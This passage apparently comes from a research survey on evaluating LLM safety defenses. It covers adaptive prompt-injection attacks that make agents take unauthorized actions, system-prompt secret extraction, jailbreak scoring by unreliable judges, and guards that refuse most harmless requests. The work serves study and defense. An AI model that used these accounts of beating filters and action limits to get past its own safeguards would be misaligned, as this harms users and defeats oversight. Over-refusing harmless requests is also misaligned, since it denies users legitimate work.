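Nasr and colleagues compared people with the search on 29 combinations of task, defense and model. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 20 of them within 800 queries.

The comparison favors people, because up to several hundred of them attempted each combination and a single success was enough. The search ran only once, and Nasr and colleagues say its results vary a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75%, about two combinations more than the search, and the other two people did worse than the search. So the 100% is good evidence that successful attacks existed, but weak evidence that a typical person attacks better than a program.

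Nasr and colleagues also warn that their figures are not comparable across defenses, because they mostly kept each original paper's benchmark. An attack on StruQ succeeded if it made the model print a particular phrase, while an attack on Meta SecAlign had to make an agent take an unauthorized action. For the filters, they gave the search the filter's confidence score, which an outside attacker would not normally see. They left out defenses that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside material, because those defenses would have blocked the attack by design in most of their scenarios.

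### How many attempts should an attacker get?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, but critics object that real attackers face limits. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives competing attacks the same limited number of queries, because queries cost money and repeated suspicious ones may alert the operator. It also compares success rates only at equal budgets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, say that the 2025 results establish whether a defense is breakable "in principle", and that attacks developed with human help are hard to repeat at scale.

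Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers normally assume a capable attacker so that a test measures the defense rather than the attacker's limits. A defense may still rely on the computation needed to break it, as encryption does, but it must require more than current technology can provide. They don't count a defense as secure by this standard if a cluster of GPUs can break it in 24 hours.

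Their own results weaken the objection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 without a defense, 14 with Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching, and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, but an attack that needs a few dozen attempts is still realistic. Monitoring for suspicious queries may not help much, because an attacker can practice on a separate account and send the victim only the finished text.

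The number of attempts an attacker can make matters more for models that resist most single attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% may be too high if an attacker can try hundreds of times.

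An attack's success rate over many attempts is hard to predict from its success rate on one. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 under adaptive attack in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The real rate rises much more slowly, probably because some tasks are far harder to attack than others.

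*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) proposes reporting how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a chosen success rate, such as 90%. This would distinguish two attacks that succeed equally often on the first attempt but whose success rates rise at different speeds with more attempts.

### Gemini 4 Argon at 150 and 320 queries

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) measured the effect of the attacker's budget directly. It used 100 scenarios in which an agent does a task for a user and the attacker tries to make it call an unrelated tool with exactly the right inputs. The attacker was a group of 16 cooperating agents, each allowed 20 attempts, for a maximum of 320. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the model resisted every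 attempt.

| Model under attack | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon was by far the most robust model, but slightly more than doubling the query budget raised the number of successful attacks on it from 13 to 34. In the 2025 tests, the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. These results show no sign of such a limit, so the model's 66% robustness may fall further with a larger budget.

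The objection to testing with unlimited attackers is therefore partly right. An operator who could reliably stop an attacker after 150 queries would face far fewer successful attacks, and a single figure for an unlimited attacker would not show that difference.

But the attacker's skill matters as well as the number of queries. With any of the three Flash models as the attacker, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios at 150 queries. An evaluator with only those attackers would have reported perfect robustness even after running a properly adaptive test.

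Kurakin and colleagues measured the 34% with Google's defenses outside the model switched off, so it is not a failure rate for the product people use. They also chose harmless goals, to separate resistance to planted instructions from the ability to recognize a harmful request. A model that follows a harmless planted instruction might still refuse a dangerous one.

In a smaller test with the outside defenses on, a weaker attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The attacker, goals and budget also differed, so the result doesn't show how much the outside defenses contributed.

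The main test may also understate what an attacker can do, because the attacking agents worked from a fixed collection of strategies. When Kurakin and colleagues let the agents add what they learned from each success to the collection, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance at 150 queries fell from 34% to 5%. They report this comparison only for that model.

Replaying existing attacks would have made the defenses look much stronger. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models fail on fewer than 1% of attacks transferred from the public competition. Although people invented those attacks through trial and error, replaying them on a newer model is a static test.

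### Filters and limits on actions

In June 2026, Ma and colleagues published results for ten prompt injection defenses on five models. Several of these defenses restrict what an agent can do, so they don't need to recognize an attack. The 2025 re-evaluation had left out this type. Progent checks each action against rules that a language model writes for the user's task and can update as the agent works. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside material, so planted text cannot add steps. It also checks where the values in each tool call came from.

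The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo attack cases. The second column gives the share of user tasks the agent completed when there was no attack.

| Defense | Tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter (filter) | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 43.9% | 0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT (limits actions) | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
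| Progent (limits actions) | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE (limits actions) | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL (limits actions) | 26.3% | 0% | 0% |

The filters lost much of their apparent protection, while Progent, ROPE and CaMeL remained effective. CaMeL scored perfectly but reduced the agent's completion of ordinary tasks to 26.3%. On AgentDyn, a set of more open-ended tasks, Progent also reduced completion to below 7% on both models tested. An attack success rate means little without the share of ordinary tasks completed, because an agent that can do almost nothing is hard to misuse.

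The test was adaptive, but the attacker was much weaker than in the 2025 study. It had six rounds to improve each attack, did not know which defense it faced, and saw only how many attempts succeeded. Against PIGuard, it succeeded 28.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 71% for Nasr and colleagues on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The studies differed in models, tasks, budgets and feedback, so no single difference explains the gap. Doubling the number of rounds raised its success rate on GPT-4o-mini only to 30.8%.

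Ma and colleagues required every adaptive attack to use new text, even when an existing attack worked better, so the adaptive figure is sometimes lower than the fixed one. A real attacker would use whichever worked, so Progent's rate in the table should be at least 8.2%. For Progent and DRIFT, the researchers also developed the attacks against a cheaper helper model than the one in the final test, which probably made those attacks less effective. Four of the six researchers had designed ROPE, so the results for Progent and CaMeL are more independent than those for ROPE.

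He and colleagues also found a large gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. They tested seven defenses on the small model Qwen3-4B. The success rate of the most successful attack on each defense averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. But they ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on 40 cases that they had selected as vulnerable, which may account for part of the gap.

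Their own defense, RETA, trains the model to check each action against the user's task. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%. This is encouraging, but its designers ran the test themselves, and none of the attackers had access to the model's internals.

### A protocol for defenses outside the model

Narisetty and colleagues propose a standard adaptive test for defenses like Progent and CaMeL, which check an agent's actions from outside the model. In their test, the attacker would know the defense's rules and optimize against them. Evaluators would also test whether the attacker can disguise where information came from, trick the user into approving an action, or extract information indirectly. They would report how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and how much extra computation the defense needs.

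The first results cover only Progent, on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defense and 4.2% with Progent. An attack written with Progent in mind succeeded 2.6% of the time. Each figure is an average over three runs. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks completed under the fixed attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls.

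This test was barely adaptive. Narisetty and colleagues used their knowledge of how Progent works to write one attack template by hand, but did not optimize it against the defense. An informed attack that does worse than a standard one may be poorly designed. The researchers suggest that their changes made the planted instructions less persuasive to the agent, and acknowledge that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defense.

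The average also includes a group of office tasks in which no attack succeeded even without a defense. Counting only the more successful attack for each of the three groups of tasks raises the average with Progent from 2.6% to 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its security tools on this kind of defense, and they describe the result as preliminary.

Ma and colleagues' test is better evidence that Progent resists attacks, because their attacker revised its attempts based on the results. Neither study rules out a stronger attack that uses only permitted actions. Checking actions also doesn't stop planted text from making an agent give its user a misleading summary.

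*RAISED* (2026) treats a failed attack more cautiously. The researchers tried an optimized attack on their new defense, but for most combinations of model and defense the attack never succeeded even once, so it had nothing to improve on. They concluded that this was no evidence of robustness, left the runs out of their results, and claimed protection only against fixed attacks.

### Output filtering

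Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) that one defense had no leaks. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and had a second model try to extract them. The attacking model took the role of the user, as in a jailbreak, and made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, revising them based on the replies.

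Long tests gave very different results from short ones. A defense that places security instructions at both ends of the prompt had leaked only minor fragments after 25 rounds, but it leaked the secrets in round 277. Four other defenses broke between rounds 39 and 247.

Deep and colleagues found no leaks through an output filter. The filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt, so an attacker's prompts cannot change its rule. Deep and colleagues ran three tests of 5,000 attacks each on the filter alone and three more on all their defenses combined. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, but six tests of that size make 30,000.

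They conclude that every defense that relied on the model eventually broke, but one of their results doesn't fit this conclusion. When they removed the filter from the combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, below the 0.30 scored for a single secret, so no reply contained a complete secret.

The filter's score of zero is also weaker evidence than it looks. The scoring counted a leak only if the reply contained an exact copy of a secret, the assistant's name or seven consecutive words of the prompt. The filter blocks the same text, so it was almost certain to score zero. A reworded or encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge.

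The attacker adapted by revising its attempts, but it used the same score to choose which ones to develop. Against the filter, that score never rose above zero, so the attacker had little more guidance than a masked gradient gives. In a stronger test, the attacker would know how the filter works, and any reply from which someone could recover a secret would count as a successful attack.

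## 2025 to 2026: corrected code and unreliable scoring in language model tests

As with Deep and colleagues' output filter, the scoring rule can greatly change the result of a language model test while the attack stays the same, and so can a detail of the code. Since 2025, several groups have measured the size of these effects.

### Three faults in attack software

*AdversariaLLM* (November 2025) presents a toolbox of 12 attacks. A companion package, JudgeZoo, contains 13 judges, which are models or rules used to determine automatically whether an attack succeeded. While building the toolbox, its developers found three kinds of fault in existing software.

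The first fault is in token filtering. GCG and similar attacks search over tokens, but a real attacker can only send text, which the system then splits into tokens, and some token sequences never result from splitting text. Suppose the attacker's string ends in "un" and the next part of the prompt begins with "able". If the model's vocabulary has a single token for "unable", the system will merge the two pieces, and the sequence that the attack tested can never occur. Existing tools convert the attacker's tokens to text and back without the surrounding prompt, so they miss merges at the string's edges. This fault makes attacks look stronger than they are, because some of their successes are impossible in practice.

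AdversariaLLM converts the whole conversation instead. Over 3,000 runs of GCG, this stricter check rejected 56.4% of candidates, compared with 54.7% for the standard version. Each run had 250 candidates, so the difference is only about four extra rejections per run, though the developers stress that the stricter check affected 94% of runs.

The second fault concerns chat templates, the model-specific markers placed around each message. A widely used model library supplies some templates that differ from those of the models' developers. A related mistake is to omit the invisible whitespace token that begins every Llama 2 reply. GCG is designed to make the model open with a set phrase such as "Sure, here is". Without the token, much of the attack's computation goes into forcing an opening that the model almost never produces, so the attack looks weaker and the model more robust than they are.

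The third fault appears when evaluators run prompts of different lengths together to save time. With the standard function, a model often replies differently than it would to the same prompts run one at a time, even if it always picks the most likely next token. This could raise or lower a success rate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the developers report that 71% of replies matched the one-at-a-time version with their code, compared with 19% with the standard function. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, in which the same model's replies agreed for 53 tokens on average, up from 7.5 with the standard function. If 71% of replies had matched for the full 256 tokens, the average would be at least 182, so either most replies were short or the two figures measure different things. On one of the six models, Phi-3 mini, the new code did slightly worse than the standard function.

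### 63% or 91% with the same attack

AdversariaLLM reports that its token corrections raised attack success by "up to 28%" on some models. The result it shows is for GCG on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, tested with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The paper doesn't say whether the gain is relative or in percentage points.

An earlier experiment by the same group almost certainly settles this. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG on the same model with and without the whitespace token. After 250 steps, the attack had succeeded on 63% of 100 HarmBench requests without the token and 91% with it. The difference is 28 percentage points, or a relative gain of 44%.

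They also ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with small changes to the setup. Each later row of the table differs from the first in one respect.

| Setup | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Developer's template, strict token filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Model library's template | 85% |
| Standard GCG token filter | 78% |
| Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| 8-bit weights | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

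Here the correct template lowered the success rate, so fixing the code doesn't always help the attacker. The token filter made almost no difference. With 100 requests, each figure has a standard error of about four points, so most of these differences could be due to chance, but the 30-point drop without a system message is too large for that explanation. AttackBench had found similar gaps between versions of the same image attack.

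GCG's fixed target phrase can also distort a comparison. Beyer and colleagues found that several models with extra safety training were extremely unlikely to begin a reply with "Sure", even for a harmless request, probably because their training data used the same kind of opening. Such a model resists attacks that aim for the phrase but may not resist others. R2D2, a model trained against GCG, resisted other attacks with the same target fairly well but remained vulnerable to PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewording the request.

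### One attack under several judges

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored eight attacks on three small models in three ways. One attack translates a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% with a keyword rule, which counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% with a trained classifier and 2.7% with a language model following detailed scoring instructions. The attack ranked first of the eight by the first two methods and last by the third.

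The replies explain much of the gap. On one model, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English. But the language model judge was not always the strictest of the three. For another attack, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, it counted 37.3% of attempts as successes, while the classifier counted none.

Even the wording of a judge model's instructions can change its scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one judge model twelve versions of its instructions and had it score replies from six models to 400 HarmBench requests. The measured rate of harmful replies shifted by up to 24.2 percentage points. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or framing shifted it by up to 20.1 points.

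These differences can change whether one model looks safer than another. Beyer and colleagues re-examined OpenAI's comparison of its o1 model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. By their reading of OpenAI's chart, an automatic judge rated 87.5% of o1's replies safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a clear difference. Human labelers rated 92% and 90% safe, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

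### A human audit of the judges

A judge's developers normally check it against human labels before releasing it, and often report high agreement. In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether this agreement holds for replies produced by attacks. The researchers ran five attack methods on four models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They labeled 2,370 replies themselves and hired people to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642, although the paper's introduction gives 6,442. Labelers rated each reply from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the reply would not have worked.

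People rated only 1,437 of the replies harmful, or about 22%. The published text swaps the percentages, giving 78% as harmful. That can't be right, because it also reports that the number of replies falls with each step up the scale.

The researchers then tested four judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. Another judge, JailJudge, rated a random harmful reply from Llama as more harmful than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

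These results understate how accurate the judges would be over a whole test, because the researchers sent people only replies that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. They left out the rest because nearly all were plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Poor accuracy on the flagged replies is still a serious problem, because those replies determine an attack's success rate.

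The researchers give three reasons why judges do worse here than on their validation sets. Attacks can produce garbled text unlike the harmful answers that judges learned to recognize. Models differ in style, so a judge that works on one may fail on another. Some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, are also harder to judge than explicit violence.

Attacks that make many attempts also give the judge more chances to record a false success. Best-of-N randomly changes the spelling of a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies as harmful. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

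The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people also rated harmful. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest. They give the corrected rates only in charts, but at the judge's overall precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 80% would fall to about 17%.

That calculation assumes one flagged reply per request. With five flagged replies and independent errors, the chance that at least one is truly harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged replies instead of stopping at the first. This probably helps less than the formula predicts, because judges were consistently wrong about some requests. A panel of judges didn't solve the problem either, since nearly all of them made the same mistake on several requests.

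The researchers also propose ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70% accuracy. They chose those requests because the judges were most accurate on them in the same data, so accuracy on new replies is likely to be lower.

Correcting the judge's errors lowered attack success here, while correcting the whitespace token raised it. A published figure may contain both errors, which can partly cancel out, so a plausible figure is little evidence that the test was sound. Judges can also err in the model's favor. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of replies could add up to 24 percentage points to the share of harmful ones that a judge missed.

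### Correcting a success rate for judge error

If people label a sample of both flagged and unflagged replies, an evaluator can correct for both kinds of error. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected result as

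observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 100 replies and has a true positive rate of 90%. The true rate is (60 − 30)/(90 − 30), or 50%, if the judge's false positive rate is 30%, but (60 − 50)/(90 − 50), or 25%, if its false positive rate is 50%.

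| | FPR 30% | FPR 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 25 |
| Harmful replies flagged | 45 | 22.5 |
| Harmless replies | 50 | 75 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 15 | 37.5 |
| All flagged replies | 60 | 60 |

In the first case, the judge's precision is 45/60, or 75%. Multiplying the observed 60% by this precision gives 45%, which is five points too low because precision doesn't count the five harmful replies that the judge missed. The audit could correct only for precision because nobody had labeled the unflagged replies.

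The correction works only if the TPR is higher than the FPR, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states. It also becomes unstable as the two rates approach each other, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the observed rate is wrong by two points, the corrected rate is wrong by 3.3 points in the first example and five in the second. For a judge close to chance, with a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 50%, the corrected rate would be wrong by 40 points, which makes the formula almost useless.

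The evaluator must also estimate the TPR and FPR from a limited number of human labels. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With human labels for 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, its variance formula gives intervals of roughly 41% to 59% for the first example and 6% to 44% for the second, even with an unlimited number of automatically judged replies. More human labels can narrow these intervals.

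A judge's error rates on one model or attack may not apply to another. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on two models that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, but its judgments give rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first model, and 76% and 16% on the second. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking about 100 judgments by hand for each new attack or defense, much as Nasr and colleagues did with their successful attacks.

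The formula also applies to single replies. If an attack instead counts as successful when any of 100 replies is flagged, the evaluator needs the error rates of that whole procedure, which will usually produce far more false positives than scoring one reply.

### What text the guard was allowed to read

When a filter, or guard, screens requests to a model, the model may also refuse some itself, and reported results usually combine both kinds of refusal. Zhang, Guan and colleagues separated them in *0%, 45%, or 99%* (August 2026). When the guard blocks a request, it returns a fixed message without passing the request to the model, so counting that exact message gives the number of guard refusals. The remaining refusals are the model's.

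They tested WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of two models that accept both text and images. Some attacks disguised the request as a programming task or a logic problem. The table gives counts per 100 requests.

| What the guard read | Blocked by guard | Refused by model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | all refusals | 0% |
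| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | about 1 | 99% |

Without a guard, attacks succeeded 39% to 60% of the time. When the guard received what the attacker sent, they succeeded 25% to 48% of the time, a reduction of 9 to 20 points. The evaluator also tested the guard on the original request from the benchmark, which a guard in real use would never receive. Attacks then succeeded 1% of the time, an apparent reduction of 38 to 59 points.

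A guard's share of refusals does not measure how much it reduces attack success. In one test, the guard blocked 28 requests, but attack success fell only from 57% to 48%. Without the guard, the model would probably have refused most of those requests or answered them harmlessly. Measuring the guard's benefit therefore requires a test with no guard.

Tests with requests written plainly in images show this most clearly. When paired with a model that refused most of these requests on its own, a text-only guard and a guard that reads images appeared similar, with 91 and 100 refusals out of 100. However, the text-only guard produced none of its 91 refusals, while the guard that reads images produced 99 of its 100. With Pixtral, a model that often complied, attacks succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that reads images.

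A different kind of defense, ECSO, asks the model whether its first answer was harmful. If so, it has the model describe any attached image in words and answer again using the description instead of the image. ECSO appeared to reduce attack success by 8 to 38 points when Zhang and colleagues gave it the plain request. When they gave it only what the attacker had sent, the change ranged from a 7-point reduction to a 4-point increase, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

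They had expected the plain request to help ECSO recognize harmful answers, but that step made no significant difference. Most of the effect came from the final step, where the model answered the plain request instead of the disguised one, so the test no longer measured resistance to the attack.

Their largest reported correction, from a 63-point benefit to three points, is less certain than the results above because they tested ECSO with and without an irrelevant image on different days. When they repeated four such comparisons in a single session, the gap between the two ways of testing fell from 33 to 60 points to 23 to 49 points.

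Some defenses are unaffected. SemanticSmooth, which rewords the incoming prompt several times and chooses among the answers, reduced the success rate of the programming disguise from 57% to 2–3% on one model. It did so whichever request its internal judge read, because it always reworded the attacker's version.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to software that doesn't clearly separate the request in the benchmark from the text the attacker sends. ECSO's reference code has a single field for both. The researchers found a similar risk in other released code, but the only published result they found to be inflated in this way was the one in their own tests.

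### What a comparable baseline needs

A comparison between two attacks or defenses is informative only if everything else, including the query budget, stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewrites requests with one that uses a fictional story. Rewriting succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 replies, while the story succeeded 32% of the time with one. When both could use up to five replies, the story reached 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. The second comparison also used one rewriting search instead of five separate ones, so the query budget may not explain the whole reversal.

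Chouldechova and colleagues found a larger mismatch in an earlier study, which reported 89% success for a method that varies a model's decoding settings and 31% for GCG. The first method could succeed on any of 392 replies per request, while GCG had only one reply. If each reply had an independent 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

Decoding settings determine how much a model's replies vary. A model that always picks the most likely next token gives the same answer each time, so repeating a request achieves nothing. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 at its software's default setting, which allows variation. With one reply per request, none succeeded under any of the three judges. With 100 replies per request, the success rate was 50% according to the language model judge and about 42% by an informal manual check. An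 attack with 100 attempts therefore has to succeed more often than 100 attempts at the unmodified request with the same settings.

The test items can affect the result just as much. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 replies to each of 160 unmodified requests and reached 83% success, close to the 88% that an earlier study had reported for its best attack. But they found that many of the 160 requests were not really harmful, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Complying with such a request is not a robustness failure, so part of the 83% does not measure robustness. Both sides of a comparison need the same requests, and people should check that answering them would be harmful.

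Using the same test items also makes a comparison more precise, as it does when image attacks are tested on the same pictures. Precision matters because the samples are often small. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations that used as few as 40 requests, often without clearly explaining how the requests were chosen.

The model version has to be the same too, including the numerical precision of its weights. This is difficult with commercial models, which companies may update or withdraw without notice. The template and system message also need to match exactly. Some templates insert the current date, so the same code can send a different prompt on another day. AdversariaLLM saves every token sent to the model, so researchers can see such changes.

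Finally, every defense needs an undefended control tested under the same conditions. The same judge should score both systems, with its error rates checked separately for each. Both systems should be tested on harmless requests as well as attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Gemini models, the setup with the lowest attack success rate refused 74% to 100% of harmless requests.

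## 2025 to 2026: the case for systematic re-evaluation, its costs and its automation

Most re-evaluations happen because a researcher takes an interest in a particular defense. Nobody is responsible for deciding which published claims need a second test. Some researchers want to make re-evaluation more systematic, and since 2025 they have measured how much of the work AI agents can do.

### Why repeat old tests?

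Later papers use earlier figures as baselines, so an inflated figure misleads people for as long as they compare against it. *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) is a well-documented example. Its method deletes random pixels from an image and fills them in, on the assumption that real images have a simple overall structure and adversarial changes don't. The paper reported 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a version with adversarial training, compared with 45.0% for adversarial training alone. Its attack used BPDA and ran for 1,000 steps, far more than most papers used at the time, but didn't average over the random choice of pixels.

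The paper was posted in May 2019. In February 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a faster version of the defense, averaging each gradient over 40 random choices. Accuracy fell to 32%, from the 51.9% its designers had reported. The same type of network reaches more than 40% with adversarial training alone, so the correction moved the defense from above that baseline to below it.

Yang and colleagues used the corrected figures from the 2018 re-test for their thermometer encoding and PixelDefend baselines. SABRE's designers did not do the same for ME-Net when they used it as a baseline in their 2024 paper. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, they knew that others had broken ME-Net but didn't mention this or try a similar attack on SABRE. SABRE's designers replied that ME-Net resembled SABRE and was highly robust "when evaluated as proposed in the original paper",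 but Tramèr and colleagues had shown that this evaluation was too weak.

Mistaken results also go on being cited because conferences have no good way to correct them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. Journals can attach a correction or force a retraction, but the largest machine learning conferences leave both to the original researchers. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers. Its paper has nearly 14,000 citations, although one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. In the dispute over Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble, the re-evaluators acknowledged their error in an email and a social media post, which few later readers will see.

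Attacks and tools also improve, as they did with AutoAttack, so even an honest test result can become outdated. Commercial language models change too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) concludes that robustness can rise or fall from one version to the next, and that the change can vary by type of harm. Anyone who relies on such a model therefore needs to test each new version, even if the previous test was flawless.

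Finally, some defenses protect systems that people use. Carlini ends the SABRE critique with this point, and asks how the field can judge defenses for complex products if it can't tell 90% robustness from 0% on the simplest datasets. This is a strong reason to re-test the filters and safety training of current language models, but a much weaker one for re-testing image defenses from 2018.

These premises justify repeating a test only when people still rely on the result and it may well be wrong. The ME-Net case counts slightly against more re-testing, because SABRE's designers already knew about a good re-evaluation and needed a reviewer to insist that they use it.

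### The objections

Carlini's running list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries by September 2025, and a continuation at Waseda University adds 2,806 from the following year. Too many of these papers propose defenses for anyone to re-test them all, even though many do not.

Even getting old code to run is difficult. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of automated attacks, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) picked 211 varied papers that proposed defenses and had public code. They spent up to a few hours on each and could reproduce only 46, or 22%. The usual obstacles were outdated software libraries and missing instructions, so the failures are weak evidence that the papers were wrong. Some defenses also need a great deal of computation. Tramèr and colleagues never directly tested the version of ME-Net with the 52.8% figure, because they couldn't get a trained copy and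 training one would have taken about ten years of processor time.

Researchers get little credit for re-evaluating published claims. The AutoAdvExBench paper notes that the field doesn't usually count breaking one defense as a research contribution, which is why published re-evaluations tend to cover around ten defenses at once. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because the standard one was badly tuned. The researcher reported this only on Twitter, saying that the field would not value a paper about it.

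Another objection is that most old defenses no longer matter. Researchers abandon ideas without formally refuting them, and a defense that nobody uses or cites does no harm. An expert who spends a week breaking one could have spent it testing a product that people depend on. The objection is largely right. SABRE's use of ME-Net shows that an old defense can return as a baseline, but this only justifies re-testing the defenses that return.

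The idea behind a broken defense may still have merit. Tramèr and colleagues say this explicitly about some of the techniques they broke, and ME-Net is a good example. When they attacked its classifier alone, without the step that deletes and restores pixels, they could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network falls to 0%. The designers had trained this classifier without adversarial examples, so training on incomplete images seems to have made it slightly robust, though a better attack might remove even that. Re-evaluators who report only that a defense is "broken" would miss such a result.

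Re-tests can also be wrong, as they were for SAP in 2018 and for Fort and Lakshminarayanan's ensemble in 2024. A false refutation is unfair to the designers and may discourage others from pursuing a good idea. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore want conferences to review critiques the way they review other papers, with the original researchers taking part. Designers of the defenses helped to correct both errors, which supports this proposal.

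### Choosing what to repeat

Nobody can re-test everything, so it makes sense to start with claims that people rely on because the defense protects a product, leads a ranking or serves as a baseline in recent papers. Among these, the best candidates are defenses that show warning signs, such as an accuracy above the solid-gray bound, or closely resemble a defense that others have broken. Checking for warning signs or a close resemblance takes minutes.

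The choice of which claims to re-evaluate should also depend on whether a plausible correction would change anyone's conclusion. ME-Net's lead over adversarial training was under eight points, and many re-evaluations have lowered accuracy by more than that. A claim with a much larger lead might hold up after a similar correction. Among equally good candidates, those with working code and a trained model should come first because they are easier to test.

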